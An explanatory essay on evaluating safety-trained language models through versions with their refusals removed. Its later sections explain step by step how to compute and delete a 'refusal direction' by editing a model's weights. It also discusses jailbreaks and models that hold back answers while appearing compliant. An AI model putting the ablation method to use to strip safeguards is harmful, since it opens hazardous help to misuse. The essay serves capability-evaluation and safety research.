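# Do models with their refusals removed show the original model's full capability?

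## Why evaluators test models with their refusals removed

A refusal-removed model is a safety-trained language model that someone has altered so that it no longer declines requests. Evaluators, the people who measure what AI systems can do, use such models to learn how much help a model could give with something dangerous, such as growing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, when the released version refuses. They test the altered model and use its score to infer the capability of the safety-trained model, called the original model. The altered model is then a stand-in for the original, and whether the inference is sound depends on what else changed when the refusals were removed.

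### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it continues a text. The weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again. As the model processes a prompt, it also computes activations, which are numbers that differ from prompt to prompt. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, from which it learns grammar, chemistry and programming. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Most refusals come from this stage. The developer may train the model on sample conversations in which the assistant declines a hazardous request. In another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's responses, and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds they rate highly more likely. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal to a working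 recipe for a nerve agent, refusal becomes the model's most likely response to that request and similar ones.

Training a model to refuse a chemistry question changes its response, but the knowledge needed to answer may remain in its weights. Filtering the training data instead keeps the model from learning the removed text. OpenAI used both methods on gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company filtered out hazardous biosecurity text, cut several biology datasets by about half, and trained the model to refuse certain unsafe requests. Removing the refusals undoes only the refusal training.

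Refusals can also come from outside the model's weights. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) count as refusal any mechanism by which a model returns a non-informative response, including separate classifiers that a company runs alongside the model to catch hazardous topics. They distinguish evaluation before safety measures ("pre-mitigation"), which estimates what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, from evaluation after them ("post-mitigation"), which measures what it does for a user who runs into them. Developers often have to make a refusal-free version specifically for pre-mitigation evaluation, because they may train for skill and refusal at the same time, which leaves them without a finished model that lacks only safety training.

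### What a refusal does to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose a benchmark on a hazardous subject has 100 questions. The model refuses 40 of them and gets 45 of the other 60 right. An evaluator who counts a refusal as a wrong answer gives it 45%. That score depends on both how much the model knows (its ability) and how often it agrees to answer (its willingness), and the evaluator can't separate the two from the score alone.

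Write *q* for the share of the 40 refused questions that the model would have got right had it tried. Its true ability on this benchmark is then

45% + 40% × *q*

and *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, so the true ability lies somewhere between 45% and 85%. The width of that range equals the refusal rate. Adding more questions of the same kind does not narrow it: a thousand questions with 400 refusals leave the same 40 points open. If the model refuses everything, it scores 0% and its ability could be anything at all.

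Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 45 right and refuses the other 40. Dividing 45 by 60 gives 75%, which is a fair estimate of its ability only if the refused questions were about as hard for it as the ones it answered. If it would have got half of the refused questions right, its ability is 65%, and if it could only have guessed among four options, its ability is 55%. Safety training teaches models to refuse questions that are hazardous, so there is no particular reason to expect the refused questions to match the others in difficulty. They could be harder or easier. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran four biology benchmarks, and the released gpt-oss refused at a substantial rate on only one, a set of long-form written questions, where it scored 0.0. After the team trained the refusals away and trained the model further on biology, it passed the human expert baseline on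 that benchmark but stayed below the experts on debugging laboratory protocols, so the benchmark it had refused was the easier of the two relative to human experts.

Researchers do not always report how they scored refusals. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same fifteen models, scoring refusals as zero and then recomputing everything without them. They found that five of the seven academic studies behind the tests do not mention refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came in the top two on four of the five tests of open argument and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. In one of those three, a game of steering the other party into saying a secret word, it refused every game, so excluding refusals leaves nothing to score.

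Their data also show that a model can be unwilling without refusing. In a test that required models to argue for a false claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of defending it. When it did defend the claim, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the models. Like the 75% in the worked example, the 91% covers only the attempts the model made, and those may have been for the claims that were easiest to argue.

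OpenAI has adopted the opposite rule for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. It counts refusals as successes, which would give 85% in the worked example, and calls the result "a conservative upper bound on performance". *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary that quotes this passage, attributes the model's few large jumps on these tests to the adjustment. In the worked example, such a jump could occur if further safety training made the model refuse ten more questions, all of which it used to get wrong. The bound would rise from 85% to 95% with no gain in capability. Under the zero rule, ten new refusals on questions it used to get right would lower the score from 45% to 35%, again with no change in capability.

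The count of 40 refusals is not very reliable. Such counts usually come from a judge, a model or classifier that labels each response as refusing, complying or harmful. Refusals from older models were easy to identify because they opened with a stock apology that a word search could find. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that Qwen 3, by contrast, begins its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not a refusal follows. The two judge models in that work agreed 84% of the time, so they would disagree on about sixteen of every hundred responses.

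Researchers define refusal differently. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instructs its judge to count a silent change of subject as a refusal, and a response that voices concern but delivers the content as compliance. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) labels responses only by whether the assistant states that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked, so a silent change of subject is not a refusal, but a stated refusal followed by the full content is. The two judges could therefore count different numbers of refusals in the same hundred responses. Safety training that aims at partial help makes refusals even harder to classify. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists "safely completing unsafe requests" among the model's improvements, and a safe completion may be neither a refusal nor the best answer the model could have given.

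### Three ways to take the refusals away

Elicitation is the prompting, training, tools and repeated attempts that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. Refusals are one obstacle to this, and an evaluator can sometimes overcome them without altering the model. For other companies' models, Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training) and sampled repeatedly to get past refusals. An evaluator can also use a matched harmless task, which needs the same skill but gives the model no reason to refuse.

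Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions covered knowledge relevant to weapons but were worded mildly enough that the models refused almost none. GPT-4o then rewrote them as open-ended requests, and the researchers kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with only 10–15% of these, and GPT-4o with half. The new wording made the models much less willing to answer, even though the subject was the same. But picking the right option from a list takes less skill than working out a procedure, and Bowen and colleagues treat the multiple-choice score as a lower bound on what the models could do without safety measures. For some hazardous skills, there may be no harmless task that tests the same ability well.

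So evaluators use one of three kinds of modified model. A refusal-ablated, or "abliterated", model has had its refusal direction deleted. This is the direction in the model's activations that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. An anti-refusal fine-tuned model is a safety-trained model that has been trained further until it complies with requests it used to refuse. A helpful-only model is a version trained, usually by the developer, to follow all requests, without harmlessness training.

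In practice the names run together. Wallace and colleagues call their altered gpt-oss both "anti-refusal" and "helpful-only", although they made it by further training on a model that already refused. (They report refusal rates near 0% on unsafe prompts, with scores on GPQA, a science benchmark, holding up.)

The kind of refusal-free model an evaluator can use depends on their access to the original. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options by the depth of access they require. A helpful-only model requires the least, since the developer can let evaluators question it without exposing its internals. Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data requires deeper access, and changing a model's activations, which ablation involves, requires the deepest. An outside evaluator of a closed model therefore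 mostly depends on the developer to provide a version without refusals, while anyone can make one from a model whose weights are public.

### Who relies on the score, and what an error costs

Developers use these scores to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold they set in advance. Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is typical in form. According to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses it if its expert-level, interactive instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, with material help beyond what public tools already offer. The threshold concerns what a model can do, and refusals are poor evidence of that. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) groups the tests that provide the evidence into automated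 question sets and multi-step tasks, red-teaming by experts who play the adversary, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who do not. Repeated refusals can lower the results of any of these tests.

Developers who publish a model's weights have a stronger reason to test it without refusals, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that testing an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. Before publishing, OpenAI fine-tuned its own model adversarially, and its internal safety advisory group concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" danger level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

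Outside evaluators are the third group. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which concerns the most advanced general-purpose AI models, signatories commit to giving evaluation teams, including external ones, adequate access to the versions with the fewest safety measures, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". They also commit to providing engineering support to find refusals that might artificially lower the estimate of a model's capabilities. Developers vary in how far they do this.

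A score can mislead any of these users by being too low or too high. As an illustration, Bowen and colleagues treat 60% accuracy on their chemistry questions as an unacceptable level. By that standard, the model in the worked example would pass with a score of 45% but fail with 75% or 85%, and those scores differ only in how 40 refusals are treated.

If an evaluation understates a model's danger, the developer releases the model with safeguards fit for a weaker one. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten the safeguards once it notices the error. It can't do this with open weights, and Wallace and colleagues cite the lack of meaningful interventions after release as a reason to weigh the added harm more heavily. Testing a version of the model with its refusals removed can prevent this error, but it can also cause it. If removing the refusals damaged the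 model's skills or left some reluctance behind, that version scores below what the original could do, and the low score looks trustworthy because the refusals are gone.

Overstating a model's danger is less alarming than understating it, but it also does harm. Bowen and colleagues propose that a model with dangerous capabilities should not be released as open weights, even if it refuses reliably, and that its developer should invest in protecting the weights from theft. If the model doesn't actually have those capabilities, researchers lose a model they could have studied and the developer pays for protection it did not need. Restricting models with cybersecurity skills also hurts defenders, who use those skills to find and patch vulnerabilities. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues against over-restricting such models for that reason.

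Testing a model with its refusals removed overestimates the original model's capability when the removal also adds ability. The biology version of gpt-oss was designed to do both, and Wallace and colleagues attribute its gains partly to the end of refusals and partly to increased biological capability. It is the right model to test when a publisher wants to know how dangerous a release could become in skilled hands, but its score is too high as a measure of what gpt-oss could do before the extra biology training.

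## What must be true for one model to stand in for another

Suppose an evaluator puts 1,000 questions on a hazardous subject to a refusal-removed model, and it gets 567 right. The evaluator concludes that the original model could answer about 567 of them. But the test measured one model and the conclusion concerns another, so the evaluator is relying on four premises:

1. Removing the refusals destroyed none of the ability that the test measures.
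2. Removing them added no ability that the original model lacked.
3. The refusal-removed model no longer refuses or holds back.
4. The elicitation was good enough to bring out what the model can do.

If all four conditions hold, the score is a fair estimate of the original model's capability, with some random error from the choice of questions.

Damage from removing the refusals makes the score too low only if it affects skills that the test uses. A model that has lost some of its French can still do as well as before on a virology test in English.

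If removing the refusals also added ability, the modified model's score overstates the original model's capability. Fine-tuning particularly risks this, because examples that teach a model to comply with hazardous requests may also contain the answers. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, point out that when fine-tuning undoes safety training, it may not be clear whether it has brought out a hidden capability or restored one the model had lost.

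A model that doesn't refuse can still answer below its full capability, which makes its score too low. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes safety training that replaces flat refusals with cautions, safer alternatives and whatever information fits within the safety limits. Its graders had a category for responses that offer safety education but no direct value for the task. A model trained this way could still give diluted answers after every refusal had been removed.

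Poor elicitation usually makes the score too low as well. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the tester elicited them. It cites a 2024 result from METR, which evaluates AI models, where changing the elicitation made a much larger difference on certain agentic tasks than changing the model version. Elicitation can also make the score too high by supplying the ability that the test is meant to measure. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a translation from French and includes a French–English dictionary.

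Good evidence for one premise does not make up for weak evidence for another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, takes this principle from the theory of educational testing, where validity is a property of a particular interpretation and use of a score, not of the test itself. A developer who shows that refusals have fallen to nearly zero has supported part of one premise but has given no evidence about damage, added ability or elicitation.

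Reynolds adds that an argument can have good evidence for each step and still fail because the steps don't connect. Suppose a developer finds that removing a model's refusals didn't harm its performance on short multiple-choice questions, and an outside evaluator then tests the same model on planning a long laboratory procedure. Both results can be sound, but the developer's result doesn't show that the removal spared the skills that long planning needs. Knowing how someone built a system doesn't supply the missing evidence either. Reynolds gives the example of legal-research software that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations because of how they had built it. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Similarly, the intent to remove only the refusals is weak evidence that the removal affected nothing else.

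### Two stand-ins with the same score

Suppose the original model could answer 700 of the 1,000 questions. Stand-in A can still answer 90% of those, but it withholds its answer on 10% of the 1,000, either by refusing or by giving a diluted answer that earns no credit. Stand-in B can still answer all 700 but withholds on 19% of the 1,000. For now, assume each stand-in withholds at the same rate on questions it could answer as on questions it couldn't.

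| | Stand-in A | Stand-in B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the original could answer | 700 | 700 |
| Questions the stand-in could answer | 630 | 700 |
| Correct answers withheld | 63 | 133 |
| Score | 567 | 567 |
| Score if the withholding stopped | 630 | 700 |

Write *k* for the share of ability that survives the removal and *w* for the share of questions on which the stand-in withholds. If the removal added nothing and elicitation was adequate, then

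score = 700 × *k* × (1 − *w*)

This gives 700 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 567 for A and 700 × 1 × 0.81 = 567 for B, so one score isn't enough to determine both unknowns.

Better prompting or further anti-refusal training could in principle bring B up to 700, but it could not raise A above 630, because A has lost the other 70 answers. Raising A's score further would require removing refusals from a fresh copy of the original with a less damaging method. That method would not help B, and it would lower B's score if it also removed less of the reluctance.

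If all the withholding is open refusal, the evaluator can tell A and B apart by counting the refusals. A gets 567 of its 900 attempts right, or 63%, and B gets 567 of 810, or 70%. If the withholding takes the form of diluted answers, the evaluator sees 433 failures for each and may attribute them all to ignorance. Reynolds makes the general point that an average can erase differences between individual answers that a later inference needs.

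The multiplication also assumes that B withholds at the same rate on questions it could have answered and questions it couldn't. If B couldn't have answered any of the 190 questions it withheld on, it would lose nothing and score 700. If it could have answered all 190, it would score 510. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) similarly estimates the "effective dangerous capability" of Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 models by multiplying each model's propensity to respond to dangerous questions by its ability on benign ones. It warns that the result may be too high if models are less capable of answering the dangerous questions.

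A stand-in's score can also match the original's capability by accident. A third stand-in, C, might have the same damage and reluctance as A, but have learned from its fine-tuning examples the answers to some questions that the original could not answer. If this adds 133 correct answers, C scores 567 + 133 = 700, which equals the original's capability even though three of the four premises have failed. On another set of questions, where the fine-tuning examples didn't help, C would score the same as A.

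### What the score is supposed to measure

So far the target has been the original model's latent ability, meaning what it could do if it made a full attempt. Philosophers make a similar distinction between people's general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she can't serve in her current situation. A safety-trained model may likewise know how to answer a question that it always refuses.

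Greenblatt and colleagues make this distinction for AI systems. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, which excludes prompts like the one with the dictionary. Their definition deliberately leaves out capabilities that appear only after fine-tuning, although they recognise that people with access to the weights could exploit them. An evaluator might therefore want to measure the original model's latent ability, the level someone with its weights could reach through further training, or the deployed model's performance with its safeguards in place.

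Suppose again that the original model has the latent ability to answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The deployed version refuses 600 of them, spread evenly, so users see 280 correct answers. A skilled person with the weights and good training data on the subject could raise the score to 820. If the refusals were removed perfectly, with no damage, no added ability and no remaining reluctance, the resulting model would score 700. That score would be a valid measure of the original's latent ability, but it would overstate what ordinary users get from the deployed version by 420 and understate what a skilled person could achieve with the weights by 120. A version trained up to 820 would correctly show what a skilled person could achieve, but would overstate latent ability by 120. The biology-trained gpt-oss was this kind of model.

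The target also determines what counts as an error. A's lost ability makes it a poor guide to the original model. But someone who downloads the weights and removes the refusals by the same crude method gets a model just like A, and 567 is the correct figure for that model. A publisher of open weights can't assume that everyone will use such a crude method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists as a research priority stress-testing openly released models to see what they could do if someone deliberately retrained them for harm. For that test, the evaluator has to train the model at least as well as a capable attacker would.

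For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the deployed version's behaviour matters more, but latent ability still matters because users find ways round the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues regard tests of the deployed model as a lower bound on the harm an adversary could do, since new jailbreaks keep appearing. In the example, a user with a partly successful jailbreak would get between 280 and 700 correct answers. Bowen and colleagues think that if a model has dangerous latent ability but refuses reliably, access through the developer's servers may still be acceptable, with appropriate restrictions. To recognise that case, the developer must measure latent ability and deployed behaviour separately.

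### Why a low score proves less than a high one

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a model's success at a task shows it has the capability, but failure is not strong evidence that it lacks it. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw, in an initial test. Other researchers then gave the same model different scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The 5% was a correct measurement of the model in its original set-up, but the model could exploit twenty times as many with different scaffolding and several attempts.

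When a stand-in succeeds at a task, the result directly shows only that the stand-in has the capability. To apply the result to the original model, the evaluator must assume that neither the removal of refusals nor the prompts supplied the ability. If that assumption holds, the original's capability is at least as high as the score. Damage, reluctance and poor elicitation cannot undermine this conclusion, because they only lower the score. To conclude that the original's capability is no higher than the score, the evaluator must rule out all three.

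Suppose a developer has decided that a model able to answer 500 of the 1,000 questions is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Stand-ins A and B both score 567, so provided that nothing added to their ability, either result is enough to show that the original needs those safeguards, however much damage A suffered. If the threshold were 650 instead, both stand-ins would fall below it even though the original, at 700, is above it.

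A high score still shows only that a model can do what the test measures. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model's success rate on a standard set of questions predicts its performance on other questions from that set, but that real-world tasks don't come from standard sets. Answering 567 questions about pathogens does not show that a model could guide a novice through growing one.

A low score from the stand-in can be evidence that the original lacks a capability if the evaluator has separate evidence about what the stand-in lost. If tests on 1,000 questions show that the removal preserved at least 90% of the relevant ability, that the stand-in withholds on at most 10% of the questions, and that elicitation was adequate, then a score of 300 implies that the original could answer at most 300 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9), or about 370. This assumes that the stand-in withholds equally often on questions it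 could and couldn't answer. If it could have answered all 100 questions on which it withheld, the limit rises to (300 + 100) ÷ 0.9, or about 444. Both limits are well below a threshold of 650. Under the same conditions, a score of 567 would be consistent with an original score of 700 or more, so it couldn't show that the original falls below the threshold.

The weak point in this calculation is the requirement that elicitation be "adequate". Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been optimal, and conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds. For deliberate misuse, though, they allow a weaker standard. The evaluator needs to find only what people could elicit, so being better at elicitation than any attacker is enough. A refusal-removed model can give the evaluator that advantage as long as attackers have no such model themselves.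 The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Bowen and colleagues address the same problem by treating scores as lower bounds and asking decision-makers to keep a safety margin. That seems sensible, although the size of the margin should depend on how large the losses are that the score doesn't show.

### If no version without safety training ever existed

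The argument so far may seem to assume a model that is the same as the original except for its safety training. No such model ever existed if the developer trained for skill and safety together. Some developers may also introduce safety measures before the later stages of training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) examines measures applied during the first and largest stage, when a model also picks up most of its general knowledge. Introducing them earlier improved compliance with benign requests, so the timing affected more than how the model handled dangerous ones. If safety training affects behaviour this widely, it is hard to say what the model would be like without it, and the objection is that there is then no definite model for a stand-in to represent.

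An evaluator can define the target by behaviour, as whether the original model would answer each question correctly if it made a full attempt. This is close to the conditional analysis of ability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states as the view that someone can do a thing if they would do it were they to try. The analysis has drawn plenty of criticism as a general theory, but an evaluator needs only a workable definition. The target is a fact about the original model, which exists, so the stand-in used to measure it need not be an earlier version of any model. Bowen and colleagues similarly define their refusal-free model as one that refuses no queries and has "similar or greater capabilities" than the deployed model in areas where neither refuses.

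That definition is too loose here because "or greater" admits stand-ins with added ability. Requiring an exact match would help, but the match can only be checked on questions that the original answers. Reynolds illustrates this problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but it equally fits the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, two refusal-removed models could agree with the original on 10,000 harmless questions, yet one could score 500 on the hazardous questions and the other 700. Agreement on harmless questions supports using a model as a stand-in only to the extent that those questions draw on the same skills as the hazardous ones.

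The behavioural definition becomes more questionable if safety training is so thorough that no reasonable prompt gets the original model to attempt a hazardous question. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the model then lacks the capability, even if a little fine-tuning would produce it. An evaluator could insist that the ability is there but suppressed, and both positions might fit every observation of the original equally well. It is easier to find out what someone with the weights could achieve, because an evaluator can train a copy and test it.

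## How ablating the refusal direction works

Ablation removes a model's refusals without any further training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, after studying 13 openly available chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In every model they found one direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Deleting it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

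### Finding the direction and deleting it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer of the model uses the list to compute new values, which it adds to the numbers already there. The list can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

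To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the activations at the same layer and token position, and took the difference of the averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share on average, such as being instructions in English, and leaves what differs between them. The researchers repeated it across layers and positions, which gave many candidate directions. They kept the one that best stopped refusals when deleted and caused them when added, with little other change in behaviour.

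Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, so comparing harmful requests with harmless ones is almost the same as comparing refused requests with answered ones. The two comparisons differ when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares refused requests with answered ones directly.

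Let r̂ be the same arrow scaled to length one. Ablation replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ᵀx is a number, the distance x extends along r̂. Multiplying it by r̂ gives the part of x that lies along r̂, and subtracting that part from x leaves the part at right angles to r̂. For example, suppose r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10). Then r̂ᵀx = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, the part along r̂ is (6.6, 8.8), and x′ is (−1.6, 1.2), whose distance along r̂ is 0. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, so the model could never use anything that lay along r̂.

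They also showed that a permanent change to the weights has the same effect:

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

W stands for any weight matrix whose output is added to the residual stream. Where the original matrix would have added (5, 10), the edited one adds (−1.6, 1.2). Once every such matrix is edited this way, none of them adds anything along r̂, so there is nothing left to delete. This holds exactly only for some model designs. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, points out that Gemma 2, Gemma 4 and two recent OLMo models rescale a matrix's output before adding it to the stream, which lets part of the deleted direction back in.

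Arditi and colleagues tested the edited weights of six models on 159 harmful requests. A classifier judged whether each response complied, so the results measure only willingness. With the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), the edited Qwen models complied with 78–84% of the requests, up from 7–10% before the edit. The edited Llama 2 models complied with only 4–23%. Without the system prompt, the edited Llama 2 models complied with 61–80%, while Qwen's rates barely changed. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording alone did not explain the gap.

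### What else the deletion removes

A difference of averages captures everything that distinguishes the two groups of requests. If the harmful ones are mostly about weapons and the harmless ones about cooking, part of r may represent the topic. Young cites a 2026 preprint by Petrov in which harmless requests matched to the harmful ones by topic gave no working refusal direction. The usual direction may rely partly on topic, or close matching may leave too little contrast to measure. The first explanation would be a problem for evaluators, because they want to test the model on the hazardous topic.

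Ablation also alters activations on harmless requests, whose component along r̂ need not be zero. If harmful requests average 11 along this direction and harmless ones average 4, lowering the 11 to 4 would make harmful requests look like requests the model normally answers. Ablation sets both to 0, so it also removes the 4 units present when the model is working normally. Young describes the direction as carrying part of the "harmless mean".

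A skill can also lose strength because its own direction overlaps with r̂. The cosine between two directions measures the overlap: it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Let s be a unit vector that the model uses for some other skill, such as keeping track of quantities in a chemical calculation, and suppose a later layer reads the skill off by computing sᵀx. If the activation is s itself, the readout is 1. If s has cosine *c* with r̂, the readout after ablation is

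sᵀx′ = 1 − *c*²

It falls to 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 of its former size with a cosine of 0.3, and to 0.75 with a cosine of 0.5.

Directions chosen at random overlap far less than this. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, one of those studied in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025), has a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√5120, or 0.014, and the readout would lose about 0.02%. Deleting one direction should therefore barely affect a skill unrelated to refusal. Skills whose directions lie close to the refusal direction are at risk, and these may include skills that a model uses mostly on hazardous subjects.

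None of this predicts a benchmark score, partly because a model picks an answer by comparing options. Suppose the right option scores 5 and the best wrong one scores 3. If ablation lowers only the right option's score, by 9% to 4.55, the model still picks it. If the scores were 3.2 and 3, the right option would drop to 2.91 and the model would pick the wrong one. The same 9% loss could turn many right answers into wrong ones, or none, depending on how close the scores were.

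The formula also describes a single step, while a model has many layers. Young notes that in other ablation studies, later layers sometimes compensate for a deleted component. Damage can also spread through later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues took two refusal directions at right angles, for which the formula predicts no loss, and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. Ablation may therefore weaken a skill with a cosine of 0 and leave one with a cosine of 0.3 intact, so evaluators have to measure the loss. In Arditi and colleagues' tests, most benchmark scores barely changed.

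### One direction, several or a region

Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an "existence proof" of such a direction, which leaves open whether others would work too, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that others do. They adjusted a vector step by step, rather than averaging activations, until deleting it stopped refusals and adding it caused them. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions, where a cone is every mixture of a few basic directions with no negative amounts. The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew.

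The directions in a cone could still all reflect one mechanism, so the researchers also looked for directions that stay equally strong in the activations, at every layer, when another is ablated. They found several. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these together suppressed more refusals, and ablating four or more suppressed more than ablating the original difference-of-means direction did. This is good evidence that refusal has separable parts, at least in that model. The researchers caution that they trained all their directions towards the same target responses, which may have limited how different the directions could be.

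In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 8B model extra safety training and examined how its activations shifted. One dominant direction governed refusal, while smaller directions at right angles to it tracked features such as role-play and hypothetical stories. Some of these smaller directions strengthened or weakened the dominant one. They suggest that the single vector usually used for refusal adds several such signals together.

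Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, for example because a request is incomplete or beyond their abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4–0.6. Yet adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests to nearly the same extent, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused. Deletion was more selective, since removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3–0.5 in the categories unrelated to safety.

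Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, looked for the number of directions needed to both cause and suppress refusal reliably, beyond which adding more helps little. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, and several different single directions worked about equally well. For refusals in general, such as those that follow an instruction to refuse everything, even five were not enough. They tested only two models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They also derived the general directions from contrasting responses and the safety directions from contrasting requests, which may explain some of the difference in results.

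Refusal might also occupy a curved region that no set of straight directions describes well. Young lists this view but notes that so far only visualisations support it.

Most of these findings are compatible, because a model can use more directions to represent refusal than must be deleted to switch it off. Young likewise notes that a representation with many dimensions doesn't show that removal requires many directions. The difference matters when the ablated model stands in for the original, because each extra deletion can reduce ability. Suppose a skill's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with each of five perpendicular refusal directions. Deleting one leaves 0.91 of the skill's readout, and deleting all five leaves 1 − 5 × 0.09 = 0.55. In the smaller of Wang and colleagues' models, deleting three or five directions began to make responses incoherent.

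### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. If so, deleting it could stop a model from recognising dangerous requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give evidence against this from three chat models of 7–8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations a few tokens later, just before the model's reply begins. At the earlier point, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the later point, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

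The researchers computed a difference of averages at each point, which gave them a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two was about 0.1. By the formula above, deleting the refusal direction would leave 99% of the harmfulness readout, though the same doubts about later layers apply.

Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test where the two directions would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from the correct "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

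Gemma's claim that yoga is dangerous fits either interpretation, because a model pushed into refusing will probably give the kind of reason that refusals usually give. The test with the added question distinguishes the two interpretations better, but not perfectly. "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction could push the reply towards "No" even if it also shifted the model's judgement of harm a little. Another limitation is that Zhao and colleagues subtracted the direction in this test rather than ablating it throughout the model. They also found that fine-tuning the models to comply with harmful requests hardly changed the measure of harmfulness in the activations.

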